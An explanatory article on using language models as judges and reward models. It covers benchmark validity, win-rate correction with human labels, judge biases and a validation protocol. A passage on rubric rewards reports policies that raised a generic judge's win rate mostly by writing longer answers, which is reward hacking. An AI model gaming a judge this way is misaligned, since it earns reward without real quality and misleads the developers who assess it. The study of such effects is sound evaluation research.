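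RewardBench 2 tested 17 reward models in training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. The policy, Tulu 3 8B, started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all trained policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. The benchmark could therefore rule out bad reward models but not identify the best of the decent ones.

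Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Their developers had built them from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model, though both lines descend from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy's line rather than download the model. These experiments did not test whether the same holds for a prompted judge, which often comes from a different company than the policy.

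Shang and colleagues used their theory to design a better measure of accuracy. It forgives a wrong ranking if the reward model scores the rejected answer below the policy's average, because training won't make such an answer more common. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies. It usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. (A further reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true quality of the answers.)

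### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and includes a list of practical tips, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly prefers the first, but explains that bullet points are easier to read. The reason doesn't affect the result on this pair, but a policy trained against that judge may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

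Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B (87.9%) and RRM-32B (88.5%). They used each to train the same policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write reference explanations for the labels and then check the judges' explanations against them. The reason was wrong in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

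Across the judges in the study, accuracy on three benchmarks correlated with the policies' later performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. The study seems to have used only seven judges, so one collapsed policy could account for much of this. Still, the result fits the argument about one-sided errors, since a judge's accuracy on easy pairs doesn't show which qualities it will reward.

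Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make it reach more of them for the wrong reasons. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Requiring a correct reason as well lowered that share to 29.2%. Policies trained with the judge that also had to give correct reasons averaged 61.7 on eight outside tests, against 59.4 for policies trained with the verdict-only judge.

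### A generic score or a rubric as the reward

Developers can replace a generic score with a rubric for each prompt and use the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets as the reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards by training Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,500 everyday prompts. In one version, o3-mini gave each answer a general grade. In the others, GPT-4.1 mini checked the answer against a rubric that o3-mini or people had written in advance.

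The researchers also tried adding criteria during training. At each step, o3-mini compared new answers with answers from an earlier version of the policy and turned the important differences into new criteria. This can catch faults that appear only after training has begun, such as self-praise in the answers.

| Reward | Score on human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
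|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Generic judge score | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Rubric by o3-mini | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 |
| Rubric by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Rubric by people, extended during training | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The generic score raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 12 points, but the win rate adjusted for answer length fell by 1.3 points. Most of the apparent improvement therefore accompanied longer answers, as one would expect if the policy had found an easy way to raise the judge's score. The generic score also raised the score on human-written rubrics.

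A fixed rubric didn't solve the length problem either. Human-written rubrics raised the plain win rate by 16 points but slightly lowered the length-adjusted one. Only the version with added criteria improved both. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the generic grades and the rubric checks came from different models.

Rezaei and colleagues explain the benefit of extra criteria with a bound on the error in each training step. The more weight the missing criteria should have had, the further the step can be from the one the true reward would give. Adding good criteria tightens the bound, but the judge still has to apply them correctly. That may be why rubrics did not solve the problems with Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges. Those rubrics also stayed fixed throughout a much longer training run, so the policies had more time to find answers that the judge misjudged.

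## What the errors do when the judge ranks models

A judge can give many wrong verdicts and still rank two chat models correctly. Developers usually compare the models by win rate, the share of answer pairs in which the judge prefers one model's answer. Wrong verdicts for one model can cancel wrong verdicts for the other, so the order changes only if the errors favour the weaker model often enough to make up for its deficit.

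### From the true win rate to the observed one

Suppose model A's answer is really better in a share w of pairs, and there are no ties. The judge is right with probability s when A's answer is better and with probability t when B's is. A then collects deserved wins on ws of the pairs and undeserved ones on (1 − w)(1 − t):

observed win rate = ws + (1 − w)(1 − t)

The table applies this to a model A that truly wins 60% of pairs.

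| s | t | Judge's accuracy | A's observed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | 56% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 54% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 74% | 38% |

When s and t are equal, errors shrink A's lead but don't change the order, as long as the judge is right more than half the time. The judge with s = 0.60 and t = 0.95 reverses the order, even though it is more accurate than the judge that is right 70% of the time. Under that judge, A appears ahead only if it actually wins more than 82% of pairs.

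Adversarial pairs could easily produce such lopsided accuracy. Suppose A follows instructions more closely and B writes more polished answers. The judge easily picks B's answer when it is better, because it is usually also more polished. But when A's answer is better, the pair is often adversarial, because B's worse answer is the more polished one. If A and B wrote in the same style, the judge would err about equally in both directions and probably rank them correctly.

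Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the true verdicts on a share r of cases, a model's observed score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Two models could therefore swap places unless their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 10 points for a judge with 95% agreement. This is the worst case, since real errors rarely all point the same way, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

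They also prove that a judge can reverse a whole ranking. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and we then use its answers as the key. Model X gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model Y gets those 80 plus ten more. X shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it matches the key on 95 questions. Y shares only ten and matches on 90, because each correct answer beyond the judge's 80 lowers a model's score by one point.

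### Biases that a script can and can't remove

Position bias need not affect a ranking, because developers control the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues measured biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. By their definition, 0.192 means that one position won 69% of the time. That looks too high, since Qwen changed its verdict on only 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places. Without ties, neither position could then have won more than 59% of the time. The published figure may be the gap between the two positions' shares of the wins, or ties may have affected it.

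If a script always put one model's answers in the favoured position instead of randomising the order, even 59% would give that model a clear lead over an equally good one. Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two biased but highly repeatable judges, had test-retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. Gemini's position bias was 0.125.

A preference for polish is harder to remove because polish comes from the model, not the answer's position. Developers can estimate how much a judge favours long answers and subtract that from the scores, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can make the results worse. One of its tests used Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked seven answers per prompt. Longer answers tended to rank higher, and correcting for length lowered the share of the true top two that the method recovered from 58%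 to 52%. The correction helped on Zeng and colleagues' pairs, where length is a poor sign of quality.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Anyone who knows s and t can solve the formula for the true win rate:

w = (observed + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the reversed ranking, this gives (0.38 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.60, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) borrows the formula from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

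In practice, developers have to estimate s and t. People label a sample of pairs from the two models, and the judge then compares the same pairs. The share of A's wins that the judge recognises estimates s, and the share of B's wins that it recognises estimates t, so the sample needs enough of both. The variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + w²·s(1 − s)/m_A + (1 − w)²·t(1 − t)/m_B] / (s + t − 1)²

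Here p is the observed win rate, n is the number of pairs the judge compares, and m_A and m_B are the numbers of labeled pairs that A and B won. Running the judge on more pairs shrinks only the first term.

In the reversed example, 100 labels of each kind and an unlimited number of judged pairs give a 95% interval of about 49% to 71%, which is not quite enough to establish that A is ahead. Using 150 of the 200 labels on pairs that A won, where the judge errs more, narrows the interval to about 50% to 70%. But if people compared 200 random pairs without an LLM judge, the interval would be about 53% to 67%.

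So a corrected judge can be less informative than the human labels used to correct it. Lee and colleagues show that, with this formula, a judge with equal s and t must be right more than about 85% of the time to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where comparisons were easier.

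The researchers also tested whether the correction restores the right order. Human votes ranked six older models, with win rates from 85.0% for GPT-4 to 20.9% for LLaMA-13B. In each of 100 random splits, they used part of the human-labeled pairs to estimate s and t and ranked the models on the rest. The last two columns show how often all six models came out in the right order.

| Judge | Labels used for correction | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
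|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

Gemini's 0% sounds worse than it is. Its average rank correlation with the human order implies one swapped pair of neighbours in practically every split. GPT-4.1 had the order mostly right already, and a correction based on few labels mainly added noise. With 40% of the labels, the correction helped. (The raw score in that row is lower because fewer pairs were left for the ranking.)

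### When labels for one model are reused for another

The correction assumes that s and t are the same for the labeled cases as for the rest. It can go badly wrong if s and t are estimated from one model's labeled answers and then used for every other model, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In that study, two judges marked answers to multiple-choice exam questions as right or wrong. Here, s is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and t is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

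On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same s and t put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points behind. The correction thus made the error much larger, and the entire interval wrongly placed Gemma behind Qwen.

The cause was that the judge could mark Qwen's answers better than Gemma's. Youden's J, defined as s + t − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The formula divides by J, so a small mismatch between the models becomes a large error when J is small.

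Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the same formula then gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++, a different method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. That is the right direction but about three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting s, t and J for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when J is low or differs between models.

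### How 97% agreement can hide a failure to detect errors

Low values of t are easy to overlook when errors are rare. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to check analyses written by other models, including whether the written explanation accurately described the code. To validate the judge, one of the researchers labeled 105 responses by hand, and the judge matched 102 of those labels (97%).

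But the judge had marked all 105 explanations as accurate, including the three that were not. Its s was 1 and its t was 0, so kappa and Youden's J were both 0. A script that always printed "accurate" would have scored the same, and no correction could recover the true rate, because the formula would divide by zero.

Three errors are too few to conclude that the judge can't detect errors. A judge that catches half of them would still miss all three one time in eight. On a separate set of 45 responses that the researchers chose for difficulty, it matched 43 labels with a kappa of 0.65, so it must have caught some errors there. The 105 responses mostly show that a random sample from strong models contains too few failures to measure t. A chat product whose models rarely ignore an instruction has the same problem, and the remedy is to deliberately label additional failures.

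### How many human labels a judge can replace

Dorner and colleagues ask how much any correction could save, given a few human labels and an unlimited supply of cheap verdicts. They prove that no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With a ρ of 0, as in the check of 105 explanations, the factor is 1 and the judge saves nothing.

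The main theorem covers judges that are no more capable than the model they assess. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5. The factor is then at most 2, so correction can't cut the need for human labels by more than half.

For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. At worst, it accepts everything, which also makes 100 mistakes, and the factor is 1.

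The theorem fits right-or-wrong grading better than pairwise comparison. In a comparison, the model's score is its win rate, so a judge with 80% agreement scores higher than a model with a 60% win rate, however capable the judge is. But the limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still holds. With w = 0.6 and s = t = 0.8, the factor is 1.5. If the two models win equally often and s and t are equal, the factor passes 2 at an accuracy of about 85% and reaches 5 at 95%.

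On MT-Bench, no judge in the 21-judge study scored above 85.1% with ties excluded, so even the strongest could do little more than double the value of single human votes there. When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, it multiplied that value by less than 2 for all six MT-Bench models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, right-or-wrong verdicts gave a factor above 2 only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges can save far more human votes on pairs with an objective difference, provided that finding the error is easier than avoiding it.

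### A judge's rank depends on the test

Developers often choose a judge by its rank on a public benchmark, but it may rank differently on their own task. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by kappa on three tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14, but the kappas in its tables support 15. Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven judges moved at least four places between tests, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all three.

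Ranks exaggerate these changes when scores are close together. On MT-Bench, Llama ranked fifth with a kappa of 0.465, and Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked fifteenth with 0.435. On JudgeBench, Llama had a kappa of 0.283 and Haiku had 0.653. Someone who chose Llama over Haiku for its MT-Bench rank would have had a judge that was barely better at matching preferences and much worse at judging correctness.

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum validation protocol with five steps:

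1. **Correct for chance.** Report kappa next to plain agreement and treat kappa as the main result.
2. **Swap positions.** Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. **Repeat the runs.** Run the same comparisons at least three times at temperature zero, with caching turned off. A cache would return stored verdicts and make any judge look perfectly reliable.
4. **Use two kinds of test.** Include at least one benchmark labeled with people's preferences and one labeled for correctness.
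5. **Check highly repeatable judges for bias.** If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, make sure that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These steps would catch Qwen's position bias and the empty agreement on the 105 explanations, but might not catch a judge that reverses a ranking. In the first table of this section, the judge that reversed the order has a higher kappa (0.50) than the judge with 70% accuracy, which kept the order (0.39). So a developer also needs s and t for the models being ranked.

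The protocol has no step for length either. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for every judge, which Norman and colleagues take as a sign that length bias has become a minor concern. But a correlation across ordinary pairs could miss a judge that prefers the longer answer mainly when that answer ignores the instruction.

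### A validation plan for one chat product

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its assistant, A, is better than the current one, B, and plans to have an LLM judge compare their answers to 5,000 real prompts. With that many pairs, sampling error is only about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the judge's own errors are the main risk.

The company first draws 600 of the pairs at random and has three raters label each one. They record whether each answer does what the user asked, which answer is more polished, and which they prefer, with ties allowed. A pair counts as adversarial if the raters agree that the more polished answer misses the request and the other doesn't. It counts as close if they split on which answer they prefer or mostly choose a tie, and as ordinary otherwise. The table shows a possible outcome with made-up numbers.

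| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | People prefer A | Judge picks A | Effect on A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 55% | 54% | −0.6 points |
| Adversarial | 15% | 80% | 50% | −4.5 points |
| Close | 25% | 50% | 40% | −2.5 points |
| All | 100% | 57.5% | 49.9% | −7.6 points |

The judge's overall result looks like a tie, although people prefer model A. Most of this discrepancy comes from the adversarial pairs, even though they are the smallest group.

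The next task is to decide how many hard pairs to label. If a judge has accuracy p on n pairs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a judge with 80% accuracy on the 456 pairs of Chat Hard, the standard error is 1.9 points and the interval is 80% ± 3.7 points. The interval is ± 4.4 points on the 319 adversarial pairs and ± 13 points on the 37 MT-Bench pairs. Chat Hard can therefore measure accuracy on adversarial pairs reasonably well but is nearly useless for close ones, even before allowing for faulty labels.

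The company's random sample contains about 90 adversarial pairs, enough to measure the judge's accuracy on them to within ± 8 points if that accuracy is 80%. Measuring it to within ± 5 points takes about 250 pairs, so the company needs 160 more. It can look for them among pairs that match a short answer with a much longer one. It should not select pairs because the judge got them wrong, since that would make the judge look less accurate than it is, as the filtering of LLMBar did for ChatGPT. If A wins most of the adversarial pairs, the company also needs extra ones that B wins, or its estimate of t will be poor.

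For close pairs, the useful comparison is between the judge's share of verdicts for A and the share of people who prefer A. When the judge's share is near 50%, measuring it to within five points takes about 385 pairs, 235 more than the random sample contains. Adding those pairs brings the total to roughly 1,000 labeled pairs.

The company should report each kind of pair separately: s and t for ordinary and adversarial pairs, and the two preference shares for close pairs, along with how often the judge's verdict flips after a swap. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 paper, warns that results can be biased when a judge's performance is uneven across the test set, and its method allows for different error rates in different parts of the set. The company can do something similar by correcting A's win rate within each kind of pair and averaging the results, weighted by each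 kind's share of the random sample. The extra hard pairs must not count toward these shares.

Before looking at the results, the company should commit to ranking A above B only if the whole interval for the corrected win rate lies above 50%. Otherwise it should call the comparison undecided or collect more labels. If it switches to another judge, it can run the new one on the same 1,000 pairs. If it replaces either assistant, it needs new human labels, because the judge may make different errors on the new model's answers.
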